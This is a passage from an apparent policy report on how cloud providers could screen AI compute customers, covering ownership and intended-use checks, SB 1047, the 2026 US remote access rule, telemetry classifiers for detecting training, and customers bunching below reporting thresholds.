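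The provider can check all this against company registers or with a screening platform. A customer can defeat these checks by using a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf. The register then shows a real shareholder with real papers, but not the person they are acting for, so a restricted company could obtain compute through a front. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with incomplete or outdated data may miss sophisticated actors, and suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit these platforms. They rate enhanced checks "medium", meaning that the checks give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can get around them. The rating is their own judgement and does not come from testing.

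The names of directors and senior managers go through the same screening. Avellar and Grunewald list five US sources: the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, and the lists of people denied export privileges, parties that BIS could not verify, and military end users. A company can appoint a director who follows someone else's orders, but it has to find a real person willing to be named on the record. Egan and Heim count a director's current post at a research institution in a country of concern towards a high-risk finding, because know-how might leak through that person. An analyst who applies this criterion carelessly will flag people for where they were born.

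Funding can reveal a buyer who appears nowhere else in the customer's file. If a company with $200,000 in the bank orders $20 million of compute, somebody else is paying. Egan and Heim treat an unclear source of capital as a warning sign and suggest that the customer might have to explain it or lose access. Audited accounts are harder to fake than bank statements, which anyone can edit. A provider can get still stronger evidence by finding an investor's phone number itself and calling to confirm the investment.

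### What the customer plans to do

Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers describe their intended use in a written declaration that covers their line of business, planned workloads and deployment regions and acknowledges prohibited uses. An auditor would then compare the declaration with registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. They give the example of a biological research laboratory whose compute use is unusually high. Because customers can falsify their own records and some countries' registers are hard to consult, they would prefer auditors with local expertise.

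They rate this line-of-business check "low", meaning that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat it. Sophisticated actors could set up or buy a front company whose business would justify heavy compute use. Buying one is especially effective because its past records are genuine. They therefore recommend the check for customers in places with a low risk of chip diversion, or as one method among several. It is the weakest check, although the risks it addresses, such as weapons design and military intelligence, are among the most serious on the list.

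A cloud provider needs to ask where the customer's staff will log in and where the finished model will go. Unlike an exporter, it doesn't have to ask where the chips will be, because it already knows. Egan and Heim would look at internet addresses and at large flows of data to or from a country of concern. A customer can disguise an address with a cheap relay service. Hiding a large data transfer is harder, though the customer could route it through a third country.

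If the customer also uses its own machines, the provider might want to inspect them, but inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to hide shipments to China, and say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

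End users matter when the customer resells compute or serves a model to others, and under the remote access rule, whether a licence is needed can also depend on them. The provider can ask for a client list and call a few of the clients. This checks whether those clients are real but can't reveal any that the customer left out, and leaving one out is probably the easiest way for a customer to deceive the provider.

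An honest customer may still have poor security, so the provider asks who can copy the model's weights, how the company protects them and whether an outsider has tested the protection. Egan and Heim would have providers confirm developers' cybersecurity practices if the voluntary commitments of 2023 became mandatory. A company whose security has never been tested can tick every box on a questionnaire in good faith, so a test report from a firm that the provider can contact is much better evidence.

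### Two lists in legislation

California came close to making some of these duties law. The legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, in August 2024. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one clause applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

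The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which mainly meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would have needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, and the email address and telephone details used for verification;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
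- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the service, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources training or running the customer's models.

A California Assembly committee analysis called these "know your customer" requirements, but they are less demanding than either research proposal. The clause doesn't mention beneficial owners, directors or end users, and it doesn't specify how an operator should assess what a customer intends. The bill placed its cybersecurity duties on developers. To limit the collection of personal data, it let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's.

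Operators faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations. The $50,000 penalty is 0.05 percent of $100 million, the minimum cost of a covered model. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders, which would probably have worried a large provider more.

The second list is in force. In January 2026, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that lets it consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. The exporter has to supply certifications, several of which concern people who will use the chips remotely:

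- No military end user or party on certain restricted lists will get remote access.
- The company receiving the chips must describe its KYC procedures for preventing such access, and the exporter passes the description to BIS.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
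- If the recipient rents out the chips, it may not transfer model weights trained on them to an end user missing from the licence application unless BIS agrees, or give a prohibited party remote access to algorithms trained on them.
- The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security.

The recipient therefore has to vet its remote users, but the rule doesn't specify which documents to collect or how to verify them. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. Until it does, the exporter is vouching for remote users it has probably never dealt with, relying on assurances from a company that wants the chips.

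### What follows a check

After reviewing a customer, an analyst has to make a recommendation. Avellar and Grunewald propose audit reports that would rate each customer's overall risk as low, medium or high. The provider would still have to decide how to act on that rating.

The provider can *approve* the customer, recording the amount of compute, the purpose and the manager who signed. It can also *approve with conditions*, such as a cap on use, a ban on resale or a deadline for better security. The January 2026 rule's limit on transferring model weights is one such condition. Conditions help when one answer is weak and the rest are sound, but somebody has to check later that the customer kept to them.

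A provider should refuse a customer that won't identify its owners or whose documents turn out to be forged. The decision is harder when a customer has answered every question and still seems odd. Asking one more specific question is then usually better than refusing on a hunch. Such refusals are unfair to the customer, and an analyst who makes them often will probably refuse foreigners more than anyone else.

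Reporting a high-risk customer to the government is a separate decision from whether to keep serving it. A provider might report a customer and keep serving it, since investigators sometimes learn more if the account stays open.

Approvals also need to expire. SB 1047 would have required a new check before each use large enough to train a covered model, which suits a customer that rents occasionally. For a customer that rents continuously, a yearly check makes more sense, with an earlier one if the company changes owners, changes its project or wants much more compute.

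In most of these decisions, the provider makes money by approving. Avellar and Grunewald would have accredited auditors review whether exporters did their checks and whether they deliberately avoided learning awkward facts. A company could still fail to report that a customer had crossed the threshold, so BIS would look for gaps by comparing the reports it receives with shipment records. Cloud providers don't ship anything, but an auditor could compare their reports with billing records instead.

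### A start-up asks for 2,000 accelerators

Maasdal Bio is a fictional Dutch start-up with 25 employees that designs enzymes for detergents. It asks a cloud provider for 2,000 H100s for 90 days at a data centre in Ireland. The order comes to 4.32 million H100-hours, more than twice the 2-million-hour boundary used in earlier examples, and costs $21.6 million at $5 per H100-hour. SB 1047 would not have covered an order of this size, because the chips could perform only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision and peak speed. The provider starts its enhanced check six weeks before the reservation begins.

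| Item | What Maasdal sends | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Register extract, articles, tax number | They match the Dutch register; the company is 14 months old |
| Owners | Share register | Two founders with 30 percent each, a Luxembourg venture fund with 28, a British Virgin Islands company with 12 |
| Directors | Names, birth dates, passports | No match on any list; one has a part-time post at a university in Shanghai |
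| Funding | Bank statement, investment agreement | $4 million in the bank; the fund confirms by telephone that it will invest another $30 million |
| Intended use | Two-page declaration | A model that predicts how stable an enzyme will be |
| Locations | List of staff and contractors | The Netherlands, and one contractor in India |
| End users | List of five clients | All real; one has a Chinese parent company |
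| Security | Questionnaire | Encryption and two-step login, but no outside test |

Identity and funding are straightforward. Had the fund never heard of Maasdal, the provider would have refused the order and reported it.

The British Virgin Islands company is below the 25 percent threshold, so the analyst could reasonably ignore it. She asks about it anyway because an order this large justifies one extra email, and Maasdal names an early investor who is not on any list.

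The director's post in Shanghai is one of the links Egan and Heim would weigh, but they don't say how many links make a customer high-risk. The analyst learns that he teaches chemistry there and has no access to Maasdal's models. She decides that the post isn't enough reason to report him, and writes down why.

Checking the intended use takes longest. The final training run for DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 took 2.8 million hours, so she asks why an enzyme model needs 4.32 million. Maasdal replies that the final run will take 1.5 million and experiments the rest. That fits the estimate that a whole project takes two to four times as much compute as its final run. She can't tell whether a model that designs good enzymes could also help someone design a toxin, so she sends the plan to an outside biologist, who considers the request large but credible and the danger small.

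The client with a Chinese parent raises a legal problem. The chips have about 31.7 million TPP, well over the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million. The rule is unclear about how much of a customer's compute counts when only one of its clients is a covered company, so the provider's lawyers would prefer to avoid testing it.

A senior manager approves the order on three conditions. Maasdal may not supply the model to that client until the provider agrees, it must pass an outside security test before copying the finished weights to its own machines, and it needs a new review if it wants more than 4.32 million hours. The approval lapses after a year.

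### True answers and hidden intentions

Even if everything Maasdal told the provider is true, one of its scientists could still use the model to look for toxins, or the founders could sell the company a month after the model is finished. Due diligence establishes facts about a company, but a register can't confirm what its staff intend, and their intentions could change after the check.

One reply is that the questions still make deception more expensive. A front company would need a plausible technical plan, directors willing to be named and an investor who can be reached by phone. Avellar and Grunewald concede that any single check can be evaded, but argue that the costs add up when a customer faces several. This argument is persuasive for smugglers working for profit, but less so for a state intelligence service, which can pay those costs without much trouble.

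To help with investigations, Egan and Heim want providers to keep records of both approvals and refusals. If police found a toxin-design model on a seized computer two years after it was trained, providers' files could show which customers had declared biological work using that much compute. Access logs like those proposed in SB 1047 could show who was using an account on the day the training began. A false declaration would also be useful evidence, because it is easier to prove that a company lied about its project than to prove what it meant to do with the result.

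The records can prevent the first harm only by deterring people who expect the police to find them. Providers also have to keep the records long enough for investigators to use them. The January 2024 proposal would have let providers delete a customer's file two years after the account closed, but copies of a model can circulate for as long as anyone keeps them. SB 1047's seven-year period would help investigators more, but a provider that kept everything on Egan and Heim's list would then hold the owners' home addresses and identity numbers for seven years.

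## Combining volume with jurisdiction, ownership and workload

The analyst who reviewed Maasdal Bio asked about its British Virgin Islands shareholder only because the order was large. If that shareholder had owned a company renting 20 accelerators, a provider that sorts customers by volume alone would not have asked about it. The same provider would have investigated a film studio that rents 1,500 accelerators to render an animated film and has never trained a model.

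A provider could correct both mistakes by also considering the customer's *jurisdiction* (where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters), *ownership* (whether the provider can find out who controls the customer) and *workload* (what kind of computing the customer does). Each of these signals produces errors too, so who gets checked depends heavily on how the provider combines them.

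### Three rules for combining signals

Let V, J, O and W each equal 1 if a signal is present and 0 if it is not:

- V: the customer used more than 2 million H100-hours in 90 days, the boundary from the earlier examples.
- J: the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, such as one under a US arms embargo.
- O: the provider can't identify the people who control the customer.
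- W: the customer's use looks like training an AI model.

With a *gate*, the provider looks at volume first and considers the other signals only for customers above the boundary. It investigates a customer if V = 1 and at least one of J, O and W is also 1.

With *alternatives*, any one signal is enough. The provider investigates if V, J, O or W is 1.

With a *weighted score*, the provider gives points for each signal and investigates customers whose total reaches a set level. The weights here are invented for illustration:

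Score = 50 × (H100-hours ÷ 2 million, up to a maximum of 1) + 30J + 30O + 30W

The provider investigates at 55 points or more.

Suppose an American provider has four customers:

| Customer | H100s for 90 days | Million H100-hours | J | O | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI laboratory | 20,000 | 43.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accounting software firm with an opaque foreign owner | 20 | 0.04 | Unknown | 1 | 0 |
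| American film studio rendering a film | 1,500 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| American weather-forecasting company | 500 | 1.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The accounting firm belongs to a holding company whose shareholders the provider can't trace, so the provider doesn't know whether the firm's ultimate parent is in a listed country. In this example, an unknown jurisdiction scores 0 because the ownership score, O, already accounts for the missing information. The weather company says it runs simulations, but its network traffic looks like model training.

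| Customer | Volume alone | Gate | Alternatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked (80) |
| Accounting firm | Not checked | Not checked | Checked | Not checked (31) |
| Film studio | Checked | Not checked | Checked | Not checked (50) |
| Weather company | Not checked | Not checked | Checked | Checked (57) |

The gate takes the provider the least work, because it traces owners and classifies workloads only for customers above the boundary. It spares the film studio an investigation, but it cannot flag a customer that volume alone would miss. The remote access rule is a narrow gate that combines volume with headquarters location and exempts commercial recommender systems. None of these four customers would trigger its licence requirement, even if they used a data centre abroad.

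If meeting any one of the four criteria (volume, jurisdiction, ownership or workload) is enough to trigger stricter checks, the provider has to assess all four. It must then trace the owners and classify the work of every customer, including a hobbyist who uses one machine at weekends, which gives up most of the savings that made tiers attractive.

The score lets several weak signs add up, but the result depends on arbitrary numbers. If the provider gave 25 points for workload instead of 30, the weather company would score 52 and avoid the check. With the weights above, no cut-off would bring in the accounting firm without also bringing in the film studio. To rank the firm above the studio, the provider would have to give an untraceable owner at least 49 points, nearly as many as the largest AI laboratory gets for its compute. A customer would also find a score hard to dispute, because no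 single fact put it over the cut-off.

### Recognising training without reading customers' data

A provider can use workload as a signal only if it can tell what its chips are doing. Training a model repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. In the *forward pass*, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the *backward pass*, the chips work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. An *optimiser update* then changes the weights. Running a finished model requires only forward passes.

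**Cluster size** is the simplest clue. Heim and colleagues observe that a customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. A provider can rule out most of its customers by size alone. It can't use size to tell the film studio from a developer with 1,500 accelerators, but the studio has less need of a fast network because its machines can render different frames independently.

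**Interconnect traffic** is more informative because the accelerators in a training run exchange results in every cycle, which makes the traffic between them rise and fall in a regular pattern. Heim and colleagues also expect large training runs to keep their chips almost constantly busy.

Providers may not record this traffic in enough detail. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Its network switches measured the combined traffic of each group of servers, so the researchers couldn't attribute the totals to individual jobs. A job on six other servers inflated the reading for a job they were studying. They also took readings once a minute, which smoothed out bursts lasting less than a second.

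*An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) shows how to link traffic to particular jobs by combining switch records with logs from a modified version of NCCL, Nvidia's software for exchanging data between chips. On rented machines the customer normally chooses this software, so a provider would probably need the customer's cooperation. The problem is smaller for the largest customers, who tend to have a group of servers to themselves.

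Power patterns differ because the training cycle has distinct stages. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times the energy of running the model over it. The speed of the optimiser update depends on how fast the chip can read and write its memory, and the chip draws less power while it waits. A sensor on a single chip can detect these changes, which a meter for a whole building blurs.

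These clues can still mislead. Machines running a weather simulation also exchange results at every step and stay busy for days, so the weather company may be telling the truth.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

The highest accuracy reported in 2025 and 2026 for telling training from all other work appears to be 98.2 percent, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to sort 30-second stretches of work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already make available, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else.

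Rahman and Tajdari collected the data from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. The non-training workloads included language models answering requests, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, and rendering. They also built a classifier using data from eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, with little or no loss of accuracy. This matters because providers regularly install new chips.

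Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, built a classifier that separates training, inference and non-AI work using power measurements alone. It reached 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second, making 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

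Although 97 percent is lower, the probe has an advantage on bare-metal servers, where the customer could falsify the chip's own readings. However, somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the method works across different hardware. Both studies also found that training is harder to detect when the customer disguises it.

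Neither figure is an error rate for customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues warned that earlier laboratory results might not carry over to real data centres, partly because researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves with standardised software. Rahman and Tajdari tested more kinds of hardware than most, but they also ran their own workloads, and eight GPUs are far fewer than the film studio's 1,500.

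A stretch of 30 seconds is also very short, and one GPU running for 90 days produces 259,200 of them. If a classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of these stretches, it would raise about 7,900 false alarms for that GPU, so a provider that investigated after a single alarm would investigate every customer. Waiting until most of a customer's stretches looked like training would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors fell at random, but they probably don't. A simulation that resembles training for 30 seconds may resemble it all week. The error rate for whole customers could therefore be well below 3 percent or, for certain industries, far above it.

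### Twenty liars among 10,000 customers

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when few customers are of concern. Suppose 10,000 customers have told their provider that they don't train models, and 20 of them are lying. Suppose the provider can classify whole customers as accurately as Rahman and Tajdari classified 30-second stretches.

The classifier flags all 20 lying customers, or possibly 19, along with 3.06 percent of the 9,980 honest customers, or 305. Only 20 of the 325 flagged customers are lying, about 6 percent. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, more than 97 percent of the alarms were correct, but well over half of their runs were training. A smaller share of alarms is correct when the thing they detect is rare, even if the classifier is no worse.

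The provider could combine the classifier with volume. Suppose the 200 largest customers include 12 of the liars:

| Rule | Liars flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged customers who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for everyone | 20 | 305 | 6 percent |
| Gate: classifier only for the 200 largest | 12 | 6 | 67 percent |
| Alternatives: the 200 largest, plus anyone the classifier flags | 20 | 488 | 4 percent |

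At the earlier rate of 20 full investigations a year, one analyst could work through the gate's list in a year, but the gate misses eight liars. Alternatives would require 25 analysts to find those eight. Which is better depends on what the eight could do with their compute. Missing them may be acceptable if they are small because they are training small models, but it is much worse if each has split a large project among several providers.

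The provider can also demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a GPU is training, and they expect providers to set a high cut-off to avoid bothering legitimate customers. If a higher cut-off reduced false alarms to 0.5 percent of honest customers and still caught 80 percent of liars, the provider would flag 16 liars and 50 honest customers. Both rates are assumptions, but raising the cut-off does reduce false alarms and let more liars through.

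The follow-up to a flag matters at least as much. Sixteen analysts would need a year to investigate 325 customers fully. If one person first spent half an hour on each customer, asking what the job was and comparing the answer with the bill, that initial check would take about four weeks. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar process. The provider identifies hardware configurations that could train a frontier model, verifies who is using them, asks what the work is, and runs the classifier to test the answer. It then follows up where useful, especially when the classifier's result is uncertain. Asking first also reduces the number of flags, because the classifier would otherwise flag nearly every customer who trains models openly.

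A false alarm that leads to an email is a nuisance, but one that leads to a report to the government could seriously harm a customer. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for such reports. On these figures, 3 percent is also too high, so the classifier's result should prompt questions but never be enough on its own to trigger a report.

### The case for looking at jurisdiction and ownership

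Volume and workload can't show which country benefits from the compute, which is what some governments care about most. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad would make up about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31 percent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of this remote use was in Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* gives these figures, citing a report by Deutsche Welle.

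If these estimates are roughly right, renting abroad has made up for a good part of what US export controls were supposed to deny. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote access rule for closing loopholes that China had "been exploiting for years", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A provider that ignored jurisdiction could not enforce such a policy. The rule restricts customers by nationality, so here a provider would check jurisdiction to apply the rule, not to guess at a customer's intentions.

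Ownership is useful for a wider range of concerns, since an untraceable owner is a warning sign for fraud, sanctions evasion and theft, whichever country the customer comes from. A provider can also ask about ownership before a customer uses any compute, whereas volume and workload become clear only later.

### The case against

One objection is that jurisdiction signals discriminate. *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry urged Washington to stop its "discriminatory measures against China", referring to US chip controls. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and the ministry has an obvious interest, but the objection has force when a provider uses nationality to guess who is dangerous. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 customers above had parent companies in listed countries and that four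 of those were lying. A provider that investigated all 400 would be wrong about 396 of them. Customers whom a classifier flags by mistake can explain what they were running, but these 396 can't change where their parent company is and would face the same investigation at every provider.

Another objection is that such signals cause trade disputes. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the remote access rule's announcement and accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Countries that host data centres could also lose business. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion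 in investment since 2021 and that analysts warn closer scrutiny could slow the sector's growth. Singapore's government is studying the effects of the rule, which could end the region's data-centre boom, according to Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026).

Some of this friction comes from the separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which is much more burdensome than a customer check. But a provider that turned away Chinese-owned customers would cause some of the same resentment, and those customers could move to a competitor that asked fewer questions. A volume threshold would give other governments less to object to, since it would apply equally to American and Chinese laboratories.

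The most practical objection is that the customers a provider most wants to find will hide. US authorities investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had diverted chips to China. They put it on a trade blacklist the week after BIS issued the remote access rule, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The diversion remains an allegation. If government investigators needed two years to reach a decision about one company, a provider's analyst is unlikely to reach one quickly from a share register.

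Jurisdiction signals may encourage companies to hide their ownership. A company that knows it will be refused if it names its Chinese parent has a reason to put a holding company in between. The provider then refuses subsidiaries that disclose their parent while serving those that hide it, and its records become less reliable for every purpose.

These objections apply much less to opaque ownership than to nationality. A provider can ask every customer the same question about its owners and respond to a missing answer rather than to a foreign owner. This will still burden some innocent customers, because families and investors have lawful reasons for using trusts and holding companies. The provider can keep that burden small by matching its checks to the amount of compute involved. The accounting firm with 20 accelerators might get one email asking who ultimately owns its holding company,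 and if it names a person who is not on a sanctions list, it could stay in Tier 1. A company with the same structure that wanted 2,000 accelerators would have to prove its answer before it got any.

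## Customers who stay just below a boundary

A company that wants 2,000 accelerators but would rather not name its owners could rent 900 instead. In the earlier examples, close checks begin at 2 million H100-hours in 90 days, which takes 926 H100s running continuously, so the provider would have no reason to ask who owns it. *Bunching* is economists' term for an unusual concentration of firms or people just below a threshold that brings extra duties. They have found it in employment law, banking and securities regulation, and in some cases they also worked out what the bunched firms were doing.

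### Using less, splitting and misreporting

Suppose a provider publishes its boundary of 2 million hours, and a year later it has 30 customers between 1.9 and 2 million hours, up from ten. Some of them may really have cut their use. A film studio might render fewer test scenes to avoid the paperwork. Others may have split their use by buying the rest from a second provider, or through a subsidiary that the first provider hasn't linked to them. Others may have misreported it, for example with the help of a reseller that credits some of their hours to another client.

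These customers look alike in the provider's billing records. But the studio has given up some compute, so it is a little less able to do whatever the provider was worried about, and the only harm is some lost work and sales. A customer that splits or misreports its use keeps all of its compute and avoids the check, which defeats the purpose of the tier.

### How a small cost stops a customer

A *notch* is a threshold where going over by a single unit adds a fixed burden all at once. A customer check creates a notch because a customer who exceeds the boundary, even slightly, has to complete the whole check. Income tax bands usually avoid this by applying the higher rate only to income above the threshold, so earning another dollar still leaves a person with more money.

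Suppose the check costs a customer $50,000 in staff time, legal fees and security testing, and each accelerator-hour is worth 50 cents more to the customer than its price. Crossing the 2-million-hour boundary is then worthwhile only if the customer wants more than 50,000 ÷ 0.50 = 100,000 hours beyond it. A customer that wants 2.06 million hours would gain $30,000 from the last 60,000, so it is $20,000 better off stopping at 2 million. A customer that wants 2.3 million would gain $150,000, which is more than the check costs, so it will cross. The provider should therefore expect a cluster of customers just under 2 million hours and almost none between 2 and 2.1 million.

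Those 100,000 hours are only 5 percent of a 2-million-hour boundary. If the boundary were 100,000 hours, a customer would have to want more than 200,000 hours before crossing it was worthwhile. An expensive check therefore distorts behaviour much more when the boundary is low.

The calculation assumes that every hour is worth the same, but customers probably do their most valuable work first. If the value of an hour fell steadily from 50 cents at the boundary to nothing at the total the customer wanted, the hours given up would be worth an average of 25 cents each. The customer would then give up as many as 200,000 hours to avoid the check.

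The provider also loses $500,000 in sales if a customer gives up 100,000 hours at $5 an hour, which is ten times the cost of the check. The provider might do better to pay for the customer's check. It also has a reason to be slow to notice that two accounts belong to the same company.

### French companies with 49 employees

In the 2000s, French companies with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee and report details of all their staff to the Labour Ministry, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated what these duties cost using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as firm size increases. In France, they found more firms than this pattern predicted just below 50 employees, a dip just above 50, and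 fewer firms than predicted at larger sizes.

From these gaps, they estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. A much smaller cost can also have a visible effect. In one of their theoretical examples, a 1 percent tax and a fixed cost of 7 percent of one worker's wage leave no firms with between 49 and 60 employees.

Using company tax returns, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) counted 1,213 companies with 49 employees in 2018 and only 537 with 50. Their study, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, was written for the French government's policy institute, France Stratégie.

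However, employers fill in the headcount on the tax return themselves. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated headcounts from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of the companies just below 50 employees had under-reported their headcount, but at 50 the share jumped to about 70 percent. Many left out just enough employees to report 49, so a company with 51 left out two.

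Companies could gain from under-reporting their headcount because the figure on their tax return was often the only public information on their size, and a union looking for companies without a works council had to rely mostly on that figure. The share of companies that had a council, or tried to elect one, rose from about 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared headcount exceeded 49. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), a longer working paper, explains that the legal headcount depends on contract details that workers and outside unions can't see, and that false declarations go unpunished in practice.

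Payroll data show some sign of companies staying small. Mikayelyan and colleagues found slightly more companies with 30 to 50 employees than the usual pattern predicts, and these companies grew a little more slowly. They describe the effects as modest. They also looked for companies that had created subsidiaries, replaced workers with machines or taken on more trainees and apprentices to avoid the threshold, but found none of these strategies in the data.

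Much of the French spike therefore came from false figures, so cost estimates that treat it as a real reduction in size are also doubtful. The lesson for cloud providers is to avoid boundaries that depend on what customers declare. A FLOP total based on the customer's description of its work, or a separate total for each project, would invite the same misreporting. Accelerator-hours are more like the payroll records, because the provider counts them and needs the count for billing.

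### US banks and listed companies

American banks seem to have actually limited their size to avoid regulation. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to annual stress tests, a cap on debit-card fees and oversight by a consumer protection agency. Stricter capital and planning rules began at $50 billion. The New York Fed (2016) cited many anecdotes of banks staying below the $10 billion line, or waiting to cross it with a big merger, and offered some supporting evidence.

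Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found more banks than expected just below both lines after the law passed. They found no such excess before the law, or at $20 billion or $40 billion, so the banks weren't simply choosing round numbers. The excess shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

Alvero and colleagues estimate that crossing $10 billion in assets costs a bank 0.41 percent of its profits, and that crossing $50 billion costs another 0.11 percent. For a $50 billion bank, the two costs total $4.16 million a year, about the salaries of 52 compliance officers. By their formula, the 0.41 percent cost is enough to stop a bank at $10 billion when it would otherwise have grown to as much as $11 billion. A bank close to its ideal size gains very little profit from growing the last few percent, so a small cost can stop it.

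These estimates are much lower than the banks' own. A regulator could likewise learn more about the burden of customer checks from how many customers avoid them than from a survey.

Some listed companies also stay just below regulatory thresholds. Several US securities rules depend on a company's *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold at the end of the second fiscal quarter. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used public floats from annual reports for 1994 to 2018 and found that companies bunched below $25 million, $75 million and $700 million while rules applied at those levels, but not in the years when no rules did.

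Companies just below the boundaries had paid out more cash to shareholders and borrowed more to replace it. They were also more likely to release bad news, which tends to lower the share price, in the quarter when regulators measured the float. They reported their float truthfully, but they had lowered it without changing their investment or other operations. A cloud customer could similarly stay below a boundary that counted all accelerators alike by switching to fewer, newer chips that provide the same compute.

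From 2007, companies below the $700 million line had 15 more days to file their reports, but Ewens and colleagues found no bunching there until 2012. From that year, staying below the line also spared newly listed companies several disclosure duties and an outside audit of their internal controls. A provider that adds only a light duty at a boundary, such as one more document, therefore probably needn't worry much about customers stopping short of it.

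### What carries over to cloud use

A cloud customer can control its total much more precisely than an employer or a bank can. It can switch machines off on day 88 and start them again when the oldest days leave the 90-day window. A provider that warns customers at 80 percent of the boundary also tells them when to start being careful. Customers who want to stay below the boundary are therefore likely to end up very close to it.

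However, many large projects can't shrink to fit under the boundary. A training run that needs 4 million hours is little use at 2 million, and the largest developers are so far above the boundary that a $50,000 check would not affect their plans. Few customers may be close enough to the boundary to benefit from staying below it. In the base case of the earlier estimate, about 240 customers worldwide rent at least 800 H100s. If their sizes are spread as evenly within each band as between bands, only about five want between 926 and 972 H100s, the range in which the cost of a $50,000 check outweighs the benefit of the extra hours. With the most uneven spread in that estimate, about 40 do.

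Real reductions are therefore a minor problem at a high boundary, but having so few customers there also makes bunching hard to detect. The French researchers had thousands of companies near their threshold, while a provider with three customers just below 2 million hours can't tell a pattern from a coincidence. Statistical tests are more promising at the lower boundary, where providers start verifying identities and have many more customers. Providers should save the distribution of customer sizes before they announce a boundary, to compare with later years. Ewens and colleagues measured bunching mainly this way, comparing years with and without each rule.

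A provider can also borrow the French method of measuring the same thing twice, once for each account and once for all accounts with the same owner. If customers cluster below the line only in the first measure, they are probably splitting their use among accounts. If the cluster remains even when use is added up across all providers, it is more likely to reflect real reductions.

The remote access rule is an obvious place to look for bunching in rented chips. A covered company can rent 757 H100s from a foreign data centre without passing the rule's threshold. If it rents one more, its supplier or operator may need a licence, which can cost much more than a customer check. BIS could count the covered companies that rent 700 to 757 H100s and compare the number with operators' records from before November 2026. If it finds a cluster, the operators may have caused it by refusing to rent out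 the 758th chip.

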